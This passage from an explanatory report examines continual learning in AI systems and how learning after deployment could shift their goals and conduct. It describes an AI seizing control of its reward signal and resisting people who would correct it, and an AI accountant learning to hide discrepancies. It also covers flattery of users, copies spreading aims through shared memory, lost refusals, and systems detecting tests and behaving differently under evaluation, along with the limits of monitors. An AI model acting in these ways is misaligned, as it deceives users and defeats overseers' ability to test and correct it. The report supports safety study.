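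One commenter objected that the model can get around the limit by writing text, because this returns what the top layers work out to the bottom layers as words. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layer-steps in sequence. If it works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, its lower layers can use that explanation from then on, and reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit its own layers. The channel is narrow, because each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A scientist's notebook is also a narrow channel, but unlike a model with fixed weights, the scientist has changed between writing the notes and reading them.

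Byrnes replied that such an explanation is only one more page of the textbook, and that the model reads it with the same weights it had when it failed to understand the other pages. Byrnes thinks no text could explain eigenvectors, in one pass through the layers, to a model that has never seen linear algebra. The commenter thinks a near-future model might find such a text, perhaps after many attempts and very inefficiently.

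The closest experiments I would point to are about learning languages, and they give both sides some support. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar of Kalamang in its context window, learned to translate into the language about as well as a person who studied the same material. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, so the model is very unlikely to have learned it in training. But later that year, Aycock and colleagues found that almost all the benefit of this kind of learning came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. Learning patterns from examples is much easier than learning a new set of concepts from a textbook, and both studies used models that are now old.

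As indirect evidence, Byrnes also notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data and that models tend to do worse in private codebases full of unfamiliar, interlocking parts. This shows that knowledge in the weights is valuable, which his critics accept, but it doesn't show that a good enough text could never substitute for that knowledge.

Even if Byrnes is right, it doesn't follow that a deployed system must change its own weights. One of his examples of real learning is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, entirely during training. The data centre could similarly run a series of fixed models, each trained on what the last one wrote, with people testing every version before deploying it. His argument requires the weights to change at some point, but not necessarily during deployment. The argument is also limited because much valuable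 research doesn't require a new field. The commenter made this point about AI research itself, which can draw on statistics, computer science and other well-developed subjects.

### Where the learning happens and who directs it

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton gave a broader reason to expect AI systems to learn from experience. They argued that models trained on human writing will struggle to go beyond what people already know, and that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and science. An agent can produce new data without limit by acting and observing the results. They imagined agents that learn over months or years, such as a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep and exercise and adjusts its advice according to what works.

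One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 mathematical proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice. Most of that practice came before it was used on a contest, but when it attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it also trained on variations of each problem until it found a solution. Changing the weights during the work helped with a very hard task. This depended on software that could check every proof, and no such software can check whether an owner will like how his accounts are presented.

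The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had proposed almost the opposite arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that people learn and work with the same brain, but AI need not combine the two. He described many separate services that each perform a limited range of tasks, and a distinct development process that gathers data, trains improved versions and tests them. The AI accountant would be split into one service that reads invoices, another that runs payroll, and so on. No service would rewrite itself, but the whole collection would keep improving.

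Patel's example of the biologist is a good objection to Drexler, since a development process that serves thousands of laboratories won't be tailored to one laboratory's slides. But the objection depends on how much custom training costs. Drexler expected AI to automate development too, and Greenblatt suggested that an AI could run the training loop for Patel's podcast. If the clerk corrects the accountant on Monday and an automated process has trained and tested a new version by Tuesday, the firm gets most of the benefit of continual learning. The main remaining difference is that Drexler's arrangement tests each new version before the firm uses it, which matters a lot for safety but makes little difference to the clerk.

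In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik went further than Patel and argued that AI systems must direct their own learning. In this report's terms, they think a general system needs autonomous learning. Bing Liu's account of human-level learning implies much the same requirement. The argument has some merit, because if the clerk has to choose every lesson, the accountant saves her less time and never learns about problems she hasn't noticed. The argument is stronger in robotics, because a machine in the physical world meets far more situations than anyone could prepare examples for. Shibhansh Dohare, a researcher in the field, told Transformer that many academics have such systems in mind when they discuss continual learning, while people who post about AI online are thinking only of language models.

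The claim that all useful general systems must direct their own learning seems too strong. Cursor's Composer keeps improving in use even though the company directs its learning. Self-direction helps most where nobody knows in advance what needs learning, which is much more true of research than of payroll.

### What systems with fixed weights have achieved

The most quoted evidence on Patel's side comes from *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They divided human-level intelligence into ten broad abilities and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each. Long-term memory storage was the only ability on which both scored zero. A related essay, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), described this as the gap whose solution was hardest to put a date on, and forecast that solving it would take a breakthrough, though probably one of ordinary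 size.

The score stayed at zero across two generations of models, which shows that larger models don't develop this ability on their own. But under the definition, a long context window used in place of memory is a workaround and earns no credit. That is reasonable for a test of the model itself, though an employer who wants to know what a system can do will count the workaround, as Ball did when his agent remembered the difficult dataset. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks bigger systems with more context will eventually look just like continual learners.

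Anthropic's figures are consistent with Lambert's view. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the number needs an outside check. It also doesn't measure how much Claude benefited from records of earlier projects. Anthropic released new models during those months, and the rise is at least what we would expect if new releases and notes can enable a system to do a lot of complex work.

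AI agents did worse in an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Patel would probably say that the agents lacked what a researcher learns over years of practice. Greenblatt might say that they had poor judgement, and that a better model could have good judgement from the start. Two projects are too few to show which explanation is right.

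AI has progressed faster in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence had forecast that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal. By the middle of 2026, AI was proving so many specialised theorems that Planned Obsolescence considered the forecast wrong, before deciding that the case was more ambiguous. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. These manuscripts challenge the view that original results require learning on the job. They don't refute Byrnes's claim, which was about inventing new concepts, because a proof of an open conjecture can use concepts that mathematicians already have.

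Expert opinion does little to settle the question. A small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers asked about agents that make lasting updates during deployment, learn efficiently from them and don't forget old skills. Five of seven respondents put the chance that such agents would be widespread within three years below 50%, and three put it below 30%. Yet four of six thought the first transformative AI systems would more likely than not be continual learners. The survey defined "transformative" systems as those that can do, without human help, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half its wages.

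The two answers are compatible if transformative AI is more than three years away, or if it appears before continual learning becomes common. But the organisers called the survey low-effort, respondents could skip any question, and the highest and lowest answers to each forecast were 70 percentage points apart. Two people also complained that the definition seemed to require weight updates. A forecast that the first transformative systems will learn continually also doesn't show that they must, because companies might build them that way to save money or increase sales.

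### Three kinds of work

For routine office work, continual learning is convenient but mostly unnecessary. An AI accountant with fixed weights can do the work as long as a clerk keeps its written instructions up to date. This fits Patel's own forecast that an AI will handle a firm's taxes years before one learns as people do. Most firms would gladly pay to be rid of the updating, and an AI that keeps its own notes file would be enough for that.

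Long projects inside one organisation are different, because a system that retains nothing from one day to the next can't run a six-month project unless people supply the missing context. Patel is right that something must carry over. The evidence so far suggests that stored notes, together with better models every few months, will be enough wherever the work leaves a good written record, as programming does. It is harder to predict whether they will be enough for work that depends on taste or unwritten habits, and Mowshowitz's six-month trial would be a good way to find out. Updating the weights for each customer might work better still, but it hasn't yet been shown to be necessary.

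In open-ended science, models with fixed weights can already extend existing fields, at least in mathematics, where others can check the results. Inventing a new field looks most likely to require changes to the weights. Byrnes's reasoning about layers is plausible, though the linear algebra experiment could overturn it. Even if such changes are necessary, a developer could make them between versions. This would be slower than letting the system train itself as it works, and competing laboratories may not be willing to wait.

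## How learning after deployment could change a system's goals and conduct

A developer that lets a system learn as it works gives up some control over what it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could leave a system with aims that nobody chose, none of which requires an attacker. The post is part of a 2026 sequence on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In the small 2026 survey of safety researchers, three of seven expected significant goal drift from agents that learn continually.

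A system's conduct can change without its goals changing. An AI accountant that stops asking about small invoices has changed its conduct, but its goal has changed only if it now aims at something new, such as a month with few interruptions. The theoretical arguments are mostly about goals, while nearly all the experiments measure conduct.

### When the job supplies the training

Before release, a developer chooses a model's training tasks and can remove those that reward cheating and add examples of honest behaviour. After release, a system that keeps learning does so from whatever work it gets, and nobody selected that work with honesty in mind. Each update makes the system slightly better at whatever the job rewards, even where that differs from the user's real interests. These updates can add up to a large change in the system unless something limits the total.

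The LessWrong post compares this to how jobs change people. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. An AI accountant that learns to avoid queries could also become less honest. At first it would learn to explain its entries clearly, which everybody wants. Once the explanations are as clear as they can be, it can only reduce queries further by putting awkward items where the owner doesn't look.

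A good objection is that the developer can keep control. It can screen the data, choose the rewards itself, as Cursor does, and add some character training to every round, meaning training that reinforces the values the developer intended. The post expresses cautious optimism that character training will become harder to override. This answer works well where all the learning passes through one company, but less well for autonomous learning. It also assumes that a small amount of the right training can outweigh a large amount of the wrong kind, which researchers can test.

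### When a system keeps its conclusions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In his example, someone notices that their ordinary moral intuitions conflict and resolves the conflicts with the utilitarian principle that welfare should be maximized. The principle also applies to cases the intuitions never covered. It may lead people to care about animals, and an extreme version could imply that killing everyone to end suffering is right.

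Suppose a business owner has told an AI accountant to keep accurate books and not to worry him, and the two instructions conflict when it finds a £300 discrepancy. The accountant reasons that accurate books matter because they let the owner sleep at night, so his peace of mind should come first. A frozen system would lose this conclusion when the session ended, but one with stored memory can save it and apply it two months later to a £30,000 discrepancy. Nobody rewarded the system for this, and each step seemed reasonable.

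Conflicting instructions can trigger such reflection, as can situations in which people have no settled preference for the system to follow. Developers may also encourage it. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them. A new view of the world can also prompt a system to reconsider its values. The philosopher Derek Parfit decided that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and then argued that nobody can coherently care a great deal about their own future welfare and not at all about other people's. Similarly, an AI that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness was an illusion would have to work out what it still valued.

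However, a capable agent can question means without questioning ends. The accountant can ask whether to chase a customer by email or by telephone without asking whether the firm ought to be paid, and developers can train an agent to leave the larger questions alone. The post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view here. It answers that any capable agent will have the habit of questioning subgoals, and that the boundary between means and ends is blurred in practice. For example, accurate books are an end for the accountant but only a means for the owner. It is therefore plausible that an agent would sometimes question the instructions themselves. That doesn't make bad conclusions likely, since an agent that reflects might also notice that it had drifted. Of the three mechanisms, this one has the least experimental evidence.

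### When copies teach each other

At present, one copy of a language model influences another mostly through people. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez described "spiral personas", which are characters that chatbots take on. These characters persuade users to post text online that brings out the same character in other chats. Copies that share a memory can influence each other without a person in between. If a copy working as an accountant at one firm writes "owners prefer not to hear about small discrepancies" in a file that every copy reads, the copies at a thousand other firms can act on it the next morning.

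Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, argues that a channel through which copies of an AI can influence later copies favours dangerous aims. A copy that wants lasting influence will try harder to shape later copies because they could carry on its work, whereas one that only wants to keep tidy accounts has no reason to care what they want. The mechanisms can also combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its job, turn the habit into a principle by reflecting on it, and then pass the principle on.

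However, Mallen's argument assumes that at least one copy already has the dangerous aim, so sharing only spreads a problem that started elsewhere. A developer that controls the shared file can also read, filter and wipe it. This objection seems right for a moderately sized text file, but it fails if the shared memory consists of numbers that nobody can interpret, or if the copies share updates to their weights. Text carries its own risk because it is easy to copy. A writer who goes by Egg Syntax has described agents that reproduce by copying their personality files and starting new agents that read them, without stealing any weights. The LessWrong post still describes opaque shared memory as the greater danger.

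### Taking control of the reward

An older argument reaches a more extreme conclusion from fewer ingredients. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that learns what its goal is from a reward signal. Their example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards by either of two hypotheses:

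- The reward is the number on the box, so the way to get more is to improve the world.
- The reward is the number that the camera sees, so the way to get more is to control what the camera sees.

Both hypotheses fit every past reward equally well. The agent can separate them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Say the box shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.01, and it plans over a million future steps. If the camera hypothesis is true, controlling the camera gains 0.4 at each step. The expected gain from finding out is therefore about

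0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000

which is far more than a few wasted steps could cost. These numbers are invented, but they show why long planning matters. An agent that cared only about the next ten steps would expect to gain 0.04 and might not bother.

Once the test succeeds, the agent has reason to protect its control of the signal for as long as possible. That would include preventing people from taking the paper away. More energy and better defences would always make its control slightly more secure. According to the University of Oxford's account of the work, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

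In a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen states six assumptions on which the conclusion depends. In simplified form, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
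4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The fourth assumption doesn't hold for a system that has stopped learning, because an agent gains nothing from an experiment if it can't learn from the result. Cohen says this too, and lists such designs among the approaches that might work. The second assumption also mostly stops applying, since learning no longer has benefits to weigh. Stopping learning doesn't affect the other four, which concern how capable the agent is, what biases it has and what is possible in the world.

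An agent with fixed weights can still satisfy the fourth assumption. If it sees its scores in its context window, it could cover the camera, see the score rise and keep the camera covered for the rest of the session. If it has stored memory, it could also leave a note for the next session. A system avoids this problem if it receives no reward signal while it works, or if it can't use what it learns about the signal. Even such a system may have settled on the wrong hypothesis during training and kept it when the developer froze the weights.

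Critics of the argument reply that training an agent with rewards doesn't make it want rewards, any more than people in general want hits of dopamine. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out where the score comes from and then pursue it, and an agent that has found this strategy effective in one setting would try it in others. He makes a persuasive case that any very general agent must be able to look for the source of a score. It's less clear that the agent would do so everywhere, including in jobs where it already has a good idea of what people want. Cohen accepts that an agent which had only seen chessboards would probably just try to win at chess, but he expects economically useful agents to model the real world, including the computers that deliver their rewards.

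The argument also concerns only AI capable of taking over the world, and Cohen doesn't think merely human-level AI poses this risk directly. He put the chance of catastrophe from AI capable of takeover at 39% or more, using estimates he deliberately tilted towards optimism. He gave only a 3% chance that the fourth assumption would fail for at least 90% of the advanced agents that incautious developers run, because he expects continual learning to be so useful that few developers will do without it. His pessimism therefore depends partly on the claim that useful systems must keep learning.

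Continual learning isn't required for an agent to seize its reward. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, its author agreed that the post should have mentioned the danger. But the author noted that a model could hijack its reward during ordinary training before release, and that an agent that learns in deployment won't necessarily have access to its reward mechanism. Learning in deployment does make such access more likely, and gives the agent more time to find it.

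### Harmless data and lost refusals

Researchers have most often measured a less dramatic effect. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and further training on harmless material can undo this. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained the language model LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems. Afterwards, 66.0% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 46.4% when they fine-tuned it on programming instead, and only 6.2% when they fine-tuned it to judge whether film reviews were positive, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

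They treated the problem as catastrophic forgetting and tried remedies that others had developed for it. The most reliable, dark experience replay (DER), stores some safety examples along with the raw scores z that the safe model gave to its possible next tokens. For the maths problems it stored 250. Fine-tuning then minimises

task error + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the changing model's scores for a stored example x, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The model can learn maths freely as long as it goes on reacting to the stored examples as it did before. With DER, 0.5% of attacks succeeded after the maths training, and the model's maths score was 22.0% rather than 24.8%.

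An alternative that penalised changes to the weights most important for safety did much worse, with 44.8% of attacks succeeding. This suggests that bounded updates may protect more if they limit changes in a system's behaviour rather than changes in its weights. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, DER held the attack success rate to 2.3%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the model also refused 14.4% of safe requests that only looked dangerous, up from 1.3%.

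A system that keeps learning would go through many such updates. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained a chat version of the same model on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. They measured safety with a score out of 100 that combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of social bias:

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
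| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor looks for the directions in which changes to the weights most affect safety. About eight directions per layer capture most of the effect. The method then removes most of each update's component along those directions. The strict version removes all of it, replacing the update g with g − VVᵀg, where the columns of V are the protected directions. After training on each subject, the method tests the model and briefly retrains it on safety examples if its refusals have fallen by more than 5%.

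The middle row is evidence against the idea that a little character training in each round will be enough, because adding safety data to every subject slowed the decline but didn't stop it. How the data is added seems to matter a great deal, since DER did well with a smaller share, though only over one round of training and on a different measure. SafeAnchor still lost about two points per subject, and Guo and colleagues tested it on no more than five subjects.

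Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that the harmless training examples that most weaken a model's safety are those that would change its weights the most. Many of these call for a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one, and training on them seems to pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Leaving them out over a sequence of four tasks cut the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% on LLaMA-3.1 and from 16.6% to 6.0% on Qwen3. The rates varied widely between stages, and the method increased computation by 51%, but it needs no safety data.

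None of these experiments involved autonomous learning. People chose the data, the order and the stopping point, and the models had at most about 8 billion weights. But the data were the sort of ordinary material that a job supplies, and that should also be true for a system that learns on its own. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests is dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, but it has only lost a restraint, which is far from gaining an aim of its own.

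### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas, comes closer to a change of goals. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave people. Training on the same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The model apparently learned something about what sort of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

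The researchers chose those examples deliberately, so the experiment doesn't resemble a system at work. Its relevance depends on whether a system could learn something equivalent on the job. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became more deceptive in other situations. If that result holds for deployed systems, an AI accountant that learned to hide discrepancies might also start deceiving people in other ways.

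The clearest public case of users' reactions changing a model for the worse also comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results, though some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

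This fits the first mechanism fairly well, because what people approved of in the moment differed from what was in their interests. OpenAI decided to use the feedback, trained a version and released it, so this wasn't autonomous learning. That also made the change easy to reverse, because the company could go back to the previous version.

### Agents that change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing autonomous learning. It studied agents that improve themselves by training their own model, building up memories, making tools, and rearranging the steps in which they work.

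In a training method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. All the models tested were less safe after this training, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps. A final round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute-Zero. Another agent at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. It stopped doing both after it was trained to operate a computer by practising tasks it had recently failed.

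Memory made one coding agent much less likely to refuse requests for harmful code, with no change to its weights. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a standard set of programming tasks three times and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Before this it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in the context window it refused 54.4%, and the rate at which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%. The notes may have pulled the model's attention towards solving problems, so this isn't clear evidence of a new goal, but either way a user who asked for harmful code was more likely to get it.

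In another test, the researchers wrote past experiences for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then gave them a new request. One agent, whose memories linked reassurance with good ratings, told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models, the agents put past success ahead of people's interests in an average of 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the test shows that misleading memories can change an agent's behaviour, but not how often agents would form such memories themselves. A separate simulation let an agent build its own memory over 100 customer conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until it gave a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

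Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving eight models pairs of similar tasks. A tool written for the first task could be reused in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. In about half of these failures the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool unsafely. These results are stronger evidence of careless programming than of changing goals, though a mistake in a stored tool does carry over into later work.

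In the last test, a program searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. The winning arrangement produced three answers and combined them. Although this looked harmless, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, and more detail makes an answer to a harmful request more harmful.

These agents generated much of their own experience, so the study is more relevant to autonomous learning than ordinary fine-tuning is. People still chose the learning method and measure of success, and the experiments ended after a few rounds or a few hundred steps. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported that agents had retrained their own models.

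### How learning could lower the risk

Continued training can also correct a system's mistakes. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described when this is enough to prevent a disaster. He called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain. A system in that situation can make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but continued training on its real work will correct them before they add up to a disaster.

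If each bad decision costs at most c, and training removes a fault after n bad decisions, the fault costs at most n × c. Suppose the accountant starts paying duplicate bills of up to £200, and the clerk checks a random tenth of its payments. On average she finds the fault at the tenth duplicate, when it has cost the firm at most about £2,000. If she can correct the accountant at once, the loss ends there. If the accountant can't learn, it keeps paying duplicates until the developer releases a new version, unless she catches each one by hand.

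The argument holds only if no single decision can be catastrophic and the people in charge can tell good decisions from bad ones. Christiano acknowledged both conditions. The first rules out an accountant that can send the firm's entire balance abroad. The second fails if the clerk's checks miss a well-hidden discrepancy, because training will then reinforce the hiding, as it reinforced flattery in GPT-4o. Continued learning therefore helps only with mistakes that somebody recognises. Christiano assumed low stakes to separate the problem of judging an AI's work from the problem of preventing a single disastrous act, without claiming that the world is low-stakes.

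In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that a fixed system can become badly suited to a changed world, while one that keeps learning can notice that people are worried or unhappy and adjust. People could also revise its rewards. Their example is an AI told to make paperclips, whose reward people could change at the first signs of concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Their argument also assumes that the system lets people change its reward, which Cohen and colleagues expect a very advanced agent to prevent. For systems that people can still overrule, Silver and Sutton have the stronger argument.

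The LessWrong post adds that continual learning could let a developer correct a bad response to a new situation quickly, and perhaps more reliably than by rewriting the system's instructions. It also warns that methods that teach skills well may not teach values as well. An agent that remembers what it did last week could better explain its reasons, provided it is honest.

Learning can also make a system easier to supervise if it stores its lessons as text, because a monitor can then see what the system has come to believe as well as what it does. One commenter on the post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than what it says, and so may be a better guide to its values. Shao and colleagues could trace the collapse in their customer service agent to a single refund because the agent's records showed when it had started to link refunds with high ratings. For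 the models that changed their weights, they had only a downward curve and could not point to a comparable event.

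## Testing and regulating a system that changes after release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do and tends to do. Testers might spend weeks asking it for help with a biological weapon, then report how much useful help they got. If the model keeps learning from its users after release, nobody knows exactly when that report stops being accurate.

### How a good test goes out of date

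The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, changes over six months of use after passing its tests, even though nobody attacks it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Other users push back when it refuses a request, many of them with good reason, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise tests by their formal wording and systematic questions, and behave more carefully during them.

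One set of tests can cover every user of a frozen model, because they all use the same model. Once copies learn from their own users, there are at least as many models as users, as the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). He imagines a model that passes an audit for bioweapons abilities and is then used in a university laboratory, where it slowly learns those abilities from ordinary research.

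A developer could give the AI accountant a year of invented memories before testing it. The safety researcher Alex Mallen has argued that the hard part is imitating how real memories cause one another, not producing enough of them. At a real firm, a note the accountant wrote in March might lead it to hold back a haulier's payment in April. The haulier complains in May, and the accountant changes the note after the owner replies. To reproduce such a chain of events, the developer needs either a very good simulation of a firm or most of a year to let real memories build up.

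The developer could also repeat the tests after release. The machine learning researcher Stephanie Chan gives two objections to this in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk from February 2026. Current tests cost too much to run continually, and a model that learns from everything it meets may learn to pass them. The developer can avoid most of the second problem by testing a frozen copy and then deleting it, so that the working model learns nothing from the test. But if the developer keeps the versions that pass and discards those that fail, a few hundred rounds will still select for faults that the test can't detect.

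Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without texts on biological threats resisted up to 300 million tokens of later training on the subject. But the models could still use such texts if they were supplied in the context window. A system that keeps learning could study them for months, whereas a frozen one loses them when the session ends. A malicious user can also supply the material one page at a time, so that no single page triggers a filter. If the system stores what it learns as text, the developer can at least filter that text as well as the incoming material.

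How much value a test loses depends on what the system learns. A few notes about suppliers should change its behaviour little, but the coding agent that stopped refusing many harmful requests had changed only its notes. Automatic monitors lose value too. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* points out that developers tune them to the released version, so they may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly and miss new kinds of failure.

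### A small risk, repeated

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a system and each copy updates itself once a day. Each update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking that copy over some safety limit, such as a minimum rate of refusing harmful requests. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. The expected number of crossings in a year is

10,000 × 365 × 1/100,000 = 36.5

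or about 36, which is one every ten days. Any single copy has less than a 0.4% chance of crossing during the year, so nearly every customer would find the product reliable. Testers would also struggle to detect a risk this small before release. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, they would have to watch about 300,000 updates without seeing a crossing.

This assumes that the copies learn separately and go wrong independently. The developer could instead train one shared model each day on everybody's lessons. At the same odds per update, the shared model would cross the limit about once in 274 years, but it would take all 10,000 copies with it. Copies that learn separately can also go wrong together if their errors have a common cause, such as a misleading article about a tax change. In the middle row of this table, they always cross in groups of 100:

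| How the copies cross the limit | How often it happens | Copies affected each time | Average crossings per year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Every 10 days | 1 | 36.5 | Almost zero |
| In groups of 100 | Every 2.7 years | 100 | 36.5 | 69% |
| All together, through a shared update | Every 274 years | 10,000 | 36.5 | 99.6% |

The average is the same in every row, but the pattern of failures the developer sees is very different. With independent errors, the developer has a small failure to learn from every ten days. If copies fail in groups, most years pass without a failure, and the developer can learn little about the risk from such a year. The last row is probably too optimistic, because an update that draws on 10,000 copies' experience is likely to change the model more than one copy's daily lesson does. If each daily update had a 1 in 1,000 chance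 of crossing, every copy would cross together about every 2.7 years.

Rollback, which means returning a copy to an earlier version, shortens crossings but doesn't prevent them. Without it, copies would spend a total of about 6,700 days over the limit in the first year. If the developer checks every copy weekly and rolls back any that has crossed, the total falls to about 130 days. If one crossing in ten is of a kind the check can't detect, the total is about 780 days, mostly from the three or four copies it misses. Rollback also can't recover a payment that the accountant has already sent.

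All these figures are based on a constant risk. If each lesson moves a copy a little closer to the limit, the risk rises with every month of use, and an early period without incidents makes the system look safer than it will be later.

### Evaluating where a system is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study how a system's behaviour changes as well as how it behaves at the start. They would describe the system at any moment by a behavioural profile, b, which covers what it can do and what it tends to do, and measure how b changes with experience.

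Evaluators would do much of this work before release in a sandbox, a closed environment for long simulated use. They might run 200 copies of the accountant through a simulated year at invented firms. They could script the events, including attempts to corrupt the system, or have other models play the owner and the hauliers and react to what it does. They could also let the accountant choose what to look into next. After each simulated month they would suspend its learning, test it and record b. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour, and how hard an attacker would have to work to produce it.

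Evaluators could then use these records to train a predictive monitor, which estimates a system's future profile from its present state and the experience it is about to have. After release, the monitor would warn the developer when a particular copy was likely to become unsafe. Bigelow and colleagues have built something similar on a small scale, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context window. The effects of months of stored memory or weight updates would be much harder to predict.

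The proposal's authors also have doubts about it. Learning systems may be chaotic, like the weather, so that two copies which start almost alike end up behaving very differently. If the difference between them starts at d and grows exponentially at a rate λ, then after time t it is about

d × e^(λt)

Suppose evaluators can measure a system's state to within a thousandth of the error that would matter, and the error in their forecasts doubles every week. Their forecasts are good for about ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about another ten weeks.

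A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. All 200 simulated accountants might settle into careful habits, even though some rare series of events would lead them to hide discrepancies. No number of good runs can prove that this second pattern doesn't exist, and an attacker can search for it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that nobody knows how common these problems are, and that developers may be able to choose learning methods that avoid them. They accept that no such method may exist for general-purpose systems. A capable system might also realise that it is in a sandbox and behave differently there. But the comparison with weather is partly encouraging, because forecasters predict tomorrow's rain well even though they can't predict rain three months ahead. A developer who can pause a copy within the hour doesn't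 need to predict its behaviour a year ahead.

### Holding updates back and undoing them

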